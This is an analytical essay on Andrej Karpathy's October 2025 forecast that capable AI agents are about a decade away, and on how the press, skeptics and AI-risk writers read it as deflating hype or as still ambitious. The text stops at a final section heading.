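# Whether "a decade of agents" was a pessimistic or a still-ambitious AI forecast

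## What Karpathy said in October 2025

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy forecast that AI agents would need about ten more years before they could do an employee's work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to search the web or run code and choosing its next step based on the results. Companies were then selling such systems as digital workers, and many in the press and the technology industry took the forecast as bad news for an overheated boom. Karpathy himself thought ten years was soon, and people have since described his forecast as both pessimistic and ambitious.

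People listened to Karpathy because of where he had worked. He received a doctorate from Stanford in 2015 and became a founding member of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. In 2017 he moved to Tesla as director of AI, where he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He left in 2022, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and, according to Fortune (2026), stayed only a year before starting an education company, Eureka Labs. He also has a large following for his lectures and posts, and coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. So in October 2025 he had first-hand knowledge of the leading laboratories but no agent of his own to sell. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he joined the laboratory that develops the Claude models, to help start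 a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training.

### The "year of agents"

Karpathy's "decade of agents" was a reply to the phrase "the year of agents". Aaron Holmes reported in *A Reality Check on Agents* that, around the start of 2025, executives at OpenAI and the business software company Salesforce said 2025 would be that year. Salesforce, Microsoft, SAP and others then pitched roughly seven types of agent for office work in areas such as coding, finance and sales. Eva Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also used the phrase. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, attributes it to Greg Brockman of OpenAI as well. Karpathy said he was not sure who had started the phrase.

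Nine months earlier, on 23 January 2025, Karpathy had written on X that "2025-2035 is the decade of agents", in a post that the consultancy Global Advisors quotes. In the same post he described people who "spin up organizations of Operators" for long jobs, such as running a whole company. Operator was an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser. In a talk that June he repeated the phrase and added that "we need humans in the loop".

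Karpathy's January 2025 post had already described an extravagant outcome, companies run by software, over the same ten-year span. This makes it harder to read the October interview as the moment he lost faith in AI.

### The opening exchange

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, on 17 October 2025. It lasts nearly two and a half hours, but most of the later dispute stems from the first three minutes.

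Patel began by asking why this would be the decade of agents and not the year. Karpathy answered that the "year of agents" slogan had "triggered" him because he saw "some over-prediction going on in the industry". He said that some very early agents were "extremely impressive" and that he used them daily, naming Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. But he also said that a great deal of work remained, and that people would be working with agents for a decade as they kept getting better.

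Patel asked what would take so long, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and to ask when he would prefer to give that person's work to Claude or Codex. Karpathy said nobody could do that yet because the agents "just don't work", and that solving the remaining problems would take about a decade.

Within a minute, Karpathy had called the same products extremely impressive and said that they did not work. The remarks are consistent because he thought the agents were good tools but useless as employees, and his ten-year forecast was for agents that could work as employees. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog entry that shares the interview's title, immediately noticed that Karpathy was using a stricter standard than his own. The day before, Willison had accepted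 2025 as the year of agents because of coding agents that run tools in a loop.

Karpathy's technical reasons were that the models lacked intelligence, handled anything beyond text poorly, could not reliably operate a computer, did not retain what a user taught them, and misread code unlike the code on the internet. He also said the models learned too little from each attempt in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers relied on to improve them.

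Karpathy expected agents to improve throughout the decade, rather than through a single breakthrough at the end. He thought fixing all the faults he listed would take roughly ten years.

### Where the ten years came from

Patel asked Karpathy why he had forecast a decade. Patel said he could see what the models lacked, but had no idea whether continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, would take five, ten or fifty years.

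Karpathy acknowledged that his estimate rested on little more than a general intuition, formed over some 15 years of working in AI research and industry and seeing how people's predictions turned out. He considered the problems hard but "tractable", and when he averaged over all of this, he said, "It just feels like" a decade.

Over the next half hour, Karpathy described much of the experience that his intuition presumably rests on, but he gave no model, range or probabilities.

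Karpathy said that people, himself included, had several times tried "to get the full thing too early" with agents. Around 2013 researchers began training agents on Atari games, and for several years much of the field, including the young OpenAI, worked on games. He called that a misstep. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, much like what companies were selling in 2025. It failed because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The field first needed language models, which help an agent interpret what is on the page.

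Karpathy also cited an exercise in which he rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network for recognizing handwritten digits and applied 33 years of later ideas to it. Better algorithms alone cut the error by half. To go further, he needed ten times as much training data, and then much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together and that none of them dominates. When Patel asked what models would look like in 2035, Karpathy assumed they would change about as much as they had since 2015.

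That last step assumes that the next ten years will resemble the last ten. thezvi objected that investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research. The objection is a good one as far as it goes, because if progress is accelerating, a sense of timing formed between 2010 and 2025 will predict advances too late. However, Karpathy made the comparison while answering a question about model design, and he never said that he had derived his date for agents from it.

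Karpathy came closer to giving a reason for his timelines when he discussed his own programming. He had just finished nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system, and coding agents had been little help. They kept trying to make his unusual code conventional. Patel remarked that this bore on whether AI could soon take over AI research, which many people expected to cause an explosion in progress. "You're getting at why my timelines are a bit longer," Karpathy replied. This was also the reason most likely to become outdated, since it depended on the products available that autumn. According to The Decoder, he later judged that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, two months after the interview.

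Karpathy supported his intuition with a record of other people's errors. He told Patel that over 15 years, very reputable people had kept getting their fast timelines wrong. thezvi accepts that forecasts of human-level AI within three years had come and gone, but adds that progress since about 2018 had still been massive compared with what people in general expected. Both observations are fair, and a researcher needs to remember the surprises to avoid guessing too late, as well as the failed forecasts to avoid guessing too early.

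### What a number like this can mean

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and then quote a *median forecast*, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Karpathy's "about a decade" is a timeline, but it is unclear whether it is also a median, and the difference matters more than it may seem.

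If ten years was Karpathy's median, and he thought agents were equally likely to arrive in any given year if they had not arrived already, the chance would be about 6.7 percent a year. He would then be giving a 13 percent chance to arrival within two years, 29 percent to arrival within five, and 25 percent to arrival after more than twenty. If he instead had in mind a list of tasks that would take eight to twelve years to finish, he would give almost no chance to any of those three outcomes.

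Two forecasters could both say "about a decade" with different levels of confidence. If a colleague expected such agents in 2027, the more confident forecaster would reject that date, while the less confident one would think it was probably wrong but wouldn't be astonished if it turned out to be right. Karpathy's phrasing ("it just feels like") sounds more like the less confident forecaster, but he never said how sure he was.

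### The post on X

The interview spread quickly, and Karpathy followed it with a long post on X. Accounts differ on whether he wrote it on 18 or 21 October, but the evidence favors the 18th. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch quotes the post under that date, and Blockchain.News' *Andrej Karpathy Discusses AGI Timelines, LLM Agents, and AI Industry Trends* (2025) has a time stamp of 8:23 that evening. Willison's entry of 18 October also links to an "essay length tweet", though he added the link as an update, possibly later. The later date probably comes from Roytburg's article, which appeared on the 21st and already included the post.

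In the post, Karpathy wrote that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read on one's Twitter feed, but "still quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". He added that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". By "otherwise" he meant without the hype at the time, which he saw as the only reason ten years sounded slow.

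If Karpathy's ten years is five to ten times the estimate at the party, the people there expected AGI in one to two years. thezvi made the same calculation and concluded that "those house parties must be crazy", since the people he followed mostly expected four to ten years. Karpathy was measuring himself against the most excited people he knew. Roytburg's article instead describes him as comparing himself with "many public predictions", a wider group, which makes him sound further from the mainstream than his own words do.

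In the post, Karpathy also switched from agents to AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better. In the opening exchange, he had talked about agents that could stand in for an employee or intern. Patel had already made the same switch in his title. AGI would have to do much more than an intern's job, so someone who reads only the post comes away with a bolder forecast than someone who stopped listening after three minutes.

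AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas *transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who use these terms expect AGI to have that effect. Karpathy expected AGI within about a decade but no jump in economic growth, so his forecast can look radical or tame depending on whether a reader cares about AGI or transformative AI.

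Karpathy was partly trying to correct other forecasts, telling Patel that he was "just reacting to some of the very fast timelines" and wanted expectations to be "properly calibrated", in part because mistakes about AI could have geopolitical consequences. He suspected that some of the exaggeration came from the need to raise money. But the newsletter Understanding AI reported that in the same interview he also described himself as "overall very bullish on technology" and did not claim that the industry was building too many data centers.

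Whether Karpathy's "decade of agents" sounds pessimistic or ambitious depends largely on what it is compared with. He offered it as a correction to a slogan that promised agents by the end of the year, and ten years seems slow beside that. It seems slower still to a company that has already sold agents as staff. A skeptic who thinks language models will never do a whole job would find the same ten years wildly ambitious.

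## The case that the forecast deflated AI hype

Karpathy's ten-year forecast disappointed anyone who had believed in the "year of agents", and many journalists' early reports on the interview presented it as a disappointment. On 21 October 2025, four days after the interview came out, Roytburg's Fortune headline asked whether an OpenAI cofounder had just popped the AI bubble, a term for AI share prices and spending that exceed what future earnings can justify. She wrote that Karpathy had sent "shockwaves through the tech world" with a sobering assessment of progress toward AGI.

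Roytburg quoted two reactions from X. Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs the prediction market aggregator TradeFox, wrote, "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will." John Coogan, who hosts the technology show TBPN, wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". He noted that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had called language models a "dead end" only weeks before.

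Jhaveri's line would be just as true if no bubble ever popped, so it works better as evidence of how much weight people gave to Karpathy's word than as a prediction. According to TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025), a summary of Coogan's show, some people on X announced that the bubble had burst and advised one another to move into "food, water, shelter, and guns". Share prices barely moved, according to the same summary.

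### What the press and the skeptics made of it

*AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025), in The Economic Times, presented Karpathy as dampening the hype about agents. *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, a newsletter article by Holmes in The Information that same week, used stronger language, describing a "brutal assessment" of what AI could do. In *AI: Waiting for AI 'God-like' AGI* (2025), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh contrasted the forecast with market expectations that he thought an "AI Bubble" was driving. He had argued for almost two years that AGI would take longer than people hoped, but he remained enthusiastic about the technology over the long term.

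The day before Roytburg's article appeared, Fortune published Jessica Coacci's (2025) *As workers fear for AI job cuts*. It told employees who worried that agents would take their jobs that one of the field's leading figures thought the technology was still far from ready. Within two days, the magazine had presented the same forecast as comfort to workers and as a threat to the boom. The two articles are compatible, because an agent that cannot do an employee's work will not take that employee's job or earn what its seller promised.

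The skeptics reacted sooner. On 18 October Gary Marcus (2025), who had criticized this kind of AI for decades, listed Karpathy's interview in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* as one of a series of blows to language models since June. The others were an Apple paper on the failures of "reasoning" models, the late and disappointing release of GPT-5, Sutton's criticism, and a public rebuke by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to an OpenAI researcher over inflated claims about mathematics. Marcus concluded that anyone who expected the current approach to be close to AGI was "delusional".

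One reader commenting under the post was even harsher, writing that to say AGI is a decade away is to admit that nobody knows what it is, how to make it or when it will come, while asking for more money. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, reported that many people now thought Marcus was right and that those who expected AGI within a few years had "just lost the war". Miessler himself expected AGI within a few years and did not concede. He thought the dispute depended on Karpathy's definition of AGI.

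### Why ten years could do damage

Company leaders had promised more capable systems much sooner. Roytburg cites Elon Musk, who expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. On Karpathy's estimate, a company that planned in 2025 to hand whole jobs to agents by 2027 would have to wait until about 2035, and a vendor counting on that sale would need eight more years of funding.

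Some buyers had begun to scale back their AI plans before Karpathy spoke. Coacci cites the research firm Gartner, which found that half of the organizations expecting to cut their customer service staff significantly by 2027 were abandoning those plans. Holmes wrote that technology leaders were telling companies to lower their expectations. Karpathy was explaining a disappointment these customers already felt, which is probably one reason so many people believed him at once.

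Another reason is that Karpathy was harder to dismiss than Marcus, who had been making similar complaints for years and whom people in the industry were used to ignoring. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and used Claude and Codex every day. He also had no laboratory to fund and no investors who needed to hear that AGI was close. Fortune (2026) describes him as an independent researcher. When Patel asked why he did not start a laboratory to solve the problems he had listed, Karpathy replied that he felt "some amount of determinism" about what the laboratories were doing and could contribute more through education. He was building a course on AI at the time.

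As an outsider, Karpathy had less reason to exaggerate, but he also saw less of the laboratories' work. Discussing new training methods, he remarked that the laboratories were "fairly closed, so who knows what they're doing now". He knew the products on sale first-hand but had less direct knowledge of what might follow them.

Karpathy's suspicion that fundraising lay behind some of the hype may have deflated it more than his ten-year forecast did. Near the end of the interview, he said that a lot of what he read on Twitter was "honestly just fundraising", or people turning attention into money. Anyone who accepts this has to doubt the people making the promises as well as their dates. But Karpathy named no company, and when he raised the same suspicion earlier in the interview, he added that he was not sure what was going on. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, took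 him to mean that the need for funds had pushed AI leaders into making unrealistic promises. That is a natural inference, but it is a firmer accusation than Karpathy made.

The ten-year figure alone probably doesn't explain why the forecast deflated hype. TBPN Digest points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is also roughly ten years, and investors cheered. It attributes the difference to Altman being a well-funded chief executive with an exciting story, while Karpathy stood outside the fundraising and described slow, incremental work. That seems right to me as far as tone goes, but expectations had also changed. By October 2025, people had spent most of a year hearing that agents had already arrived.

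### Two critics who disagreed

Coogan and Marcus both grouped Karpathy with Sutton, which made each man's criticism look stronger. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and had recently won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. People in the industry had used his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" to justify building ever larger language models, but he rejected those models on Patel's podcast.

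Patel uses the phrase "dead end" in the title and introduction of his conversation with Sutton, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Sutton argued that language models copy what people say and cannot predict what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal that would make one action better than another, and in normal use they do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He said a system without a goal was "starting in the wrong place". He expected machines that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he doubted that developers could build such machines by adding this kind of learning to language models.

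About three weeks later, Patel put Sutton's view to Karpathy, who disagreed. A zebra, he said, runs after its mother minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal that the animal never learns. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate text from the internet, which Karpathy thought was a practical way to reach a useful starting point. He was not sure that the single algorithm Sutton wanted, one that learns everything from scratch, exists. He also called reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, "terrible", though better than what came before it.

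The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* places Karpathy alongside Sutton in a "growing group of critics" who find language models useful but fundamentally limited. Both agreed that current models fail to learn on the job, but Sutton concluded that developers should start with something other than language models, whereas Karpathy wanted to keep them and add what was missing.

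This disagreement hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether agents will replace staff next year, since Marcus and Karpathy both give reasons to doubt that they will. It matters a good deal to Marcus's argument, because his full title claims both that AGI is not imminent and that language models are not the "royal road" to it. Karpathy supports the first claim but offers little support for the second, because he thought agents had to be built on language models and guessed that the AI of 2035 would still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way.

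### "At least a decade"

Karpathy said the work would take "about a decade". Roytburg wrote that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away", Holmes wrote "at least a decade" in The Information, and Parekh wrote "a decade or more". Coacci quoted Karpathy's original words, and The Decoder wrote "around ten years".

After two hours of hearing about defects, it is easy to turn "about ten years" into "at least ten years", but this changes the forecast. A forecaster who says "about ten years" allows for error in both directions and could comfortably accept arrival in seven, which "at least ten years" rules out. Readers who reduce "at least ten" to a single figure will also pick a later one, perhaps fifteen or twenty. All three writers who altered Karpathy's estimate made it more pessimistic.

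### What Karpathy called "slop"

The word "slop" was remembered longer than most of the interview. In 2026 Rob Wiblin introduced a podcast episode by recalling that Karpathy had "called AI agents 'slop'" the previous October. The Economic Times had said much the same in its headline, and told readers he was describing the then-current generation of autonomous AI systems.

The word came up about 35 minutes into the interview, after Patel asked why coding models had been so little help with nanochat, Karpathy's small ChatGPT-like system. Karpathy answered that some programmers refuse to use the models at all, some, including him, write the code and let a model complete their lines, and others vibe code with agents. He thought agents were good at routine code. He had let them write part of a report, and they had helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he did not know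 well.

The coding models hindered Karpathy's work on the rest of nanochat. For example, he had written his own routine to keep eight processors synchronized during training, and the models kept suggesting the standard tool he had deliberately left out. They also added safeguards he did not need and used outdated functions. He then said that GPT-5 Pro, which he consulted when he had twenty minutes to spare, was surprisingly good compared with what existed a year earlier. He said only afterward that the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop."

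In that setting, "slop" most naturally means the code that agents produce when a programmer hands them the whole job. thezvi also applies the remark to vibe coding. Roytburg quotes another warning from Karpathy that fits this interpretation, about "mountains of slop accumulating across software" if the work was done badly.

Karpathy's remarks gave The Economic Times some basis for its headline. He had said that vibe coding was what the agents do, and in the opening minutes he had said that agents "just don't work" as employees. But he used the word "slop" about coding agents on an unusual program, and he did not apply it to agents that answer customers or update sales records. The newspaper also ended its quotation at "We're at this intermediate stage," leaving out his next sentence, "The models are amazing." Roytburg included that sentence, but much further down than the "slop" remark.

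Karpathy's verdict should worry some buyers more than others, depending on the code they need. thezvi presumed that Karpathy had a very high standard for "not slop" and that his problems were unusually hard for the models. A company that needs ordinary web pages could get far more from the same agents. thezvi still accepted the episode as evidence for longer timelines.

### Half of a sentence

Journalists also used Karpathy's post on X selectively. In one sentence of it, he described himself as pessimistic compared with people at a San Francisco party but optimistic compared with the skeptics. Roytburg kept only the pessimistic half. The Decoder, Parekh, Marcus and Coacci left the sentence out, and Coacci instead used a passage in which Karpathy asked for tools that would consult him when unsure and help him learn.

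Schwarz quoted both halves and liked what he called Karpathy's "not-doomer, not-skeptic" position, though his own timeline was closer to the party's.

To her credit, Roytburg reported that Karpathy denied his forecast was gloomy, and she quoted his "very bullish" remark. Someone who read her article to the end therefore had grounds to dispute its headline. But the article did not mention that Karpathy also had skeptics in mind and considered himself an optimist compared with them.

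### Lee's reply

Lee objected to any attempt to claim Karpathy for one side. He had recently attended a conference in Berkeley where many people expected AGI soon, and had sat on a panel there with Marcus. He agreed with neither camp. He wrote in Understanding AI that he had nodded along to the interview, in which he heard frustration with both extremes.

The best evidence against the skeptics was Karpathy's refusal to say that the industry was building too many data centers. He brought up the railroads and the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s himself, but he expected people to use what the companies were building. Skeptics such as Ed Zitron, who expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years, believe the opposite. The newsletter article *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* also separates Karpathy's message from those of Marcus and Zitron, and from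 warnings of a bubble.

Lee also checked a statistic that skeptics often cited. Marcus, citing an MIT study, had written that 95 percent of companies running AI pilots found little or no return, and Coacci put a similar figure beside Karpathy's forecast. Lee found that the 95 percent referred to custom tools built for businesses. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40 percent of the time. A successful pilot is far from an artificial employee, but the 40 percent figure makes it hard to argue that the technology was useless in the meantime.

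For most of the interview, Karpathy was arguing against people who expected too much too soon. Lee is less convincing when he finds Karpathy equally frustrated with skeptics there. Lee quotes his complaint about seeing things on his Twitter timeline that made no sense, but in Patel's transcript Karpathy gives it as the reason he sounds pessimistic, so he is referring to the hype. His impatience with skeptics is much plainer in the post on X.

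The journalists who treated the forecast as bad news were therefore right about whom it was bad for. If Karpathy was right, Musk's date was wrong by about nine years, and companies that had sold agents as staff for 2025 had sold something that did not yet exist. Businesses that needed such agents within two or three years to justify their spending had good reason to worry. Those that could wait until 2035 had less reason, because Karpathy also said that people would solve the problems, though they were difficult.

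## The case that ten years is still a short timeline

Six months before Karpathy's interview, Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board during its 2023 leadership crisis, argued that forecasts like his were short. Toner (2025) wrote in the subtitle of her 1 April essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". Karpathy's ten years would end in the mid-2030s.

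### How the old debate ran

Before ChatGPT, Toner writes, people with "short timelines" claimed only that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because the preparations could take years or decades. These included safety research, better security at the leading companies, and international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build.

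People with "long timelines" replied that they saw no evidence of very advanced AI coming in, say, the next 30 years. They preferred to work on the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions. Toner thinks this disagreement was sensible, because only one side believed there was something to prepare for. Skeptics who say "ten years" today can no longer cite that lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

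Toner cites a 2016 post from the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy to show how bold short timelines once sounded. By her count, it was an 8,500-word defense of a better than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. The post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Karnofsky was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree with that figure, though he was highly confident about 1 percent.

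Karnofsky had little evidence to work with. In the best survey he knew of, from 2014, leading researchers gave a median year of 2024 and a mean of 2034 for a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. He suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, so he relied more on long discussions with three junior researchers, including Dario Amodei. He also had to consider the skepticism of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a later note, Open Philanthropy still called its view of AI's chances over the next several decades "very contentious".

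Karnofsky's 2036 is within a year or so of Karpathy's date. Karnofsky, a careful writer, needed thousands of words in 2016 to argue that such a date had a one in ten chance of being right. When Karpathy gave a similar date as his best guess in 2025, much of the press reported it as a retreat. By then Amodei was running Anthropic and predicting 2026 or 2027.

Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI and Karpathy was forecasting AGI, which are slightly different events. But one of Karnofsky's more detailed criteria was AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at roughly the cost of human workers, and Karpathy's definition of AGI, taken literally, comes close to that.

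### Whether the skeptics moved

The most striking part of Toner's case is the claim that skeptics have shortened their timelines. Wiblin (2026) summarized it for his podcast audience in January 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* He said that Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus used to think AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all, and "now think it's probably about 10 years away". LeCun's and Marcus's own statements only partly support this.

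LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that human-level AI would not come "any time soon". DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) quotes him explaining that he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", which ruled out anything before the end of 2028. In an interview with Brown University (2026), he said that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it, which rules out anything before 2031. Both times he excluded about the next five years, so the excluded period did not shorten between these two statements.

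LeCun came closest to a ten-year forecast when discussing "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that they might take about a decade to mature. He regards them as the way past the limits of language models, so the remark suggests that he could imagine human-level AI in the 2030s. But a mature world model may not be able to do a person's job, and he told Brown that the problem was "almost certainly much harder than we think". His forecast is therefore closer to "a decade or more" than "about ten years".

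Marcus is harder to place because he took the optimistic side in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, an early 2023 debate with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow. Marcus said that AGI would come "quite possibly before the end of this century". He argued that he would still be right even if it needed seven more discoveries and researchers made one per decade. Booch thought it would take a few generations.

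Marcus seems to have kept roughly that position. The host of the podcast Keen On America introduced a later interview, given after Marcus's 2024 book, by saying that Marcus expected no AGI in 2027 "or perhaps even 2050", but did expect it by 2100. The wording is the host's, and "perhaps" leaves open the possibility of AGI before 2050. In another post, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Marcus stood by his prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029, which is consistent with either 2035 or 2095. He mentioned Karpathy's decade approvingly in October 2025, but did not commit to that date himself.

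The philosopher Toby Ord restated Toner's point more cautiously in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He wrote that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, without naming LeCun or Marcus. This version is easier to defend and keeps most of the force of Toner's essay, because her argument depends on how the meaning of "long" has changed and would hold without one famous example.

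### "Ten years isn't comfortable either"

Wiblin called the last part of his episode "Even long timelines are short". He had spent much of the episode explaining why people moved their AGI dates back during 2025, and he took most of their reasons seriously.

One reason was that companies had trained models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. The models improved at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight. Another reason was the computing power required. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from giving them longer to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there were not enough chips in the world to keep multiplying that time.

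Wiblin asked his audience to suppose that the slower forecasters were right, and that in ten years a machine could do all the intellectual work that people do, while getting faster and cheaper each year as computers do. His argument therefore does not depend on believing the companies' promises. He thought two years was "nowhere near enough time" to prepare for the social, economic and military consequences, and added that ten years "isn't comfortable either."

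thezvi, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had made a similar argument just after the Karpathy interview, although he thought the forecast was too slow. He wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for working agents, but that the same ten years would be "slow but less crazy" for full AGI. He suspected that Karpathy's standard for an agent was so high that only something close to AGI could meet it.

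thezvi objected more to what people concluded from the number. He described a "wise world weary realist" who says that AGI is ten years off and will arrive gradually, and infers that life will stay mostly normal and nobody need fear losing control of the technology. thezvi disputed that inference, but not the date or the gradual arrival. He wrote that ten years "is still not that much time" and that a gradual transition "ends up in the same place". He had noticed the same habit in Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called AGI far away and, when pressed, meant something like ten years.

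thezvi also collected reactions from people who worry about the risks of AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos on AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position against hype, since it would still be "a very alarming situation". The forecaster Peter Wildeford wanted people to accept two claims together: that current AI was slop sold with dishonest marketing, and that a staggering transformation was 5 to 20 years away and deserved major policy action now. thezvi agreed fully with the second claim and partly with the first.

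He is right that a slow start does not make the eventual change small. But a gradual transition would let governments and companies see and correct early failures, which they could not do if everything changed within a few months. thezvi grants this, saying that extra years provide "some time, which we might be able to use well". How reassuring ten years should be therefore depends on what people can get done in that time.

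### What fits into ten years

Large public projects often take most of a decade. The European Commission proposed the GDPR, a data protection law, in January 2012, and it began to apply in May 2018. Treaties can take longer. Ireland called at the United Nations for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

Research fields also grow slowly. Ord recalls in Forethought that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and governments were competing for their advice. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years to have an effect, including time to plan, sell to a publisher, write and print it, and for people to read it.

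The uncertainty in a ten-year forecast makes the schedule tighter than these figures suggest. Suppose ten years is Karpathy's median, with the same chance of arrival each year. If a government began a law like the GDPR on the day of his interview, there would be about a one-in-three chance that AGI arrived before the law applied. For a treaty that took twelve years, the chance would be better than even. On the narrower reading of eight to twelve years, the law would apply before AGI arrived, but the treaty would probably be late.

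These examples also show that ten years is long enough to be useful, and Ord draws the same conclusion. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but later decided this was a mistake, because he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. He now recommends founding organizations, training students and doing basic research alongside more urgent work. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that governments should guard against AI arriving early while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

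Ten years is short for anyone who plans to wait before starting. Dafoe's field could advise governments in 2026 because he began building it when most people thought the subject was premature. A government that hears "a decade" and puts off its first draft of AI regulation until 2030 would have about five years left, less than the GDPR needed.

Nobody has shown that AI laws must take as long as the GDPR did, and frightened governments sometimes act within weeks. But Ord expects that governments that wait for the uncertainty to clear will have only "knee-jerk responses" left. The argument from preparation time is strongest for work that money and panic cannot easily speed up, such as training experienced researchers and building trust between rival countries.

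### What the objections change

One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested correcting its title to say that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered, "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in technology might know even less about physics.

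In 2016, Karnofsky similarly warned that people who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it. Ord notes that the timelines forecast by thousands of researchers at academic conferences shortened by about 30 percent between 2022 and 2023, which is some evidence of a shift outside the companies. But those researchers also work on AI, so their forecasts are not evidence of what the physicists think.

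The objection limits Toner's claim about who changed their minds, but it does much less to weaken the claim that ten years is short. Anyone who expects to retire before AI can do their job would find Karpathy's forecast astonishingly fast.

Academic doubt about language models is weaker evidence than it may appear. Fortune reported in March 2025 that most academics in the field seemed to share LeCun's view that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. That view is about one method, and LeCun is working on another that he thinks could mature in about a decade.

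Writers who think AGI by the early 2030s is extremely unlikely pose a more serious challenge. They argue that researchers would first have to discover a new approach and then spend years developing it. Their view contradicts the version of Karpathy's forecast that assumes an equal chance each year, which gives a 38 percent chance of AGI within seven years. It does not strictly contradict his ten-year date, because AGI could fail to appear by 2032 and still arrive in 2035. But if Booch is right that AGI is generations away, that date is wrong.

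Toner, Wiblin and thezvi cannot answer Booch by pointing out how short ten years is, because that has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct. But they can argue for preparing now without showing that it is. Karnofsky thought a 10 percent chance within twenty years helped justify making AI a major priority, so someone who considers Karpathy much too optimistic can still agree that preparation should begin. Only near-certainty that AGI is far off would defeat the argument, and that is hard to defend when, as Ord observes, well-informed experts disagree by decades.

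John Coogan raised a different doubt, in a passage that thezvi quotes. He wrote that a decade is "what people always say" about big technological shifts, such as space travel, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. If "ten years" merely means "not soon", nobody should plan around it. LeCun's statements give this doubt some support, since the five-year period that LeCun ruled out kept moving forward as time passed. Wiblin also gives a reason why the date might slip. Until about 2032 the industry can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. After that there will be far less left to take, and he expects a "slower grind" if AGI has not arrived by then. Even so, AI forecasts as a group have not behaved like fusion forecasts. The predicted wait for AI has become shorter, as Toner described.

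None of this helps a customer who bought an agent in 2025 expecting it to do an employee's work that year. Toner and Wiblin are asking whether society has enough time to prepare, but a company can reasonably ask whether its investment will take too long to pay off.

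## What exactly was supposed to take ten years

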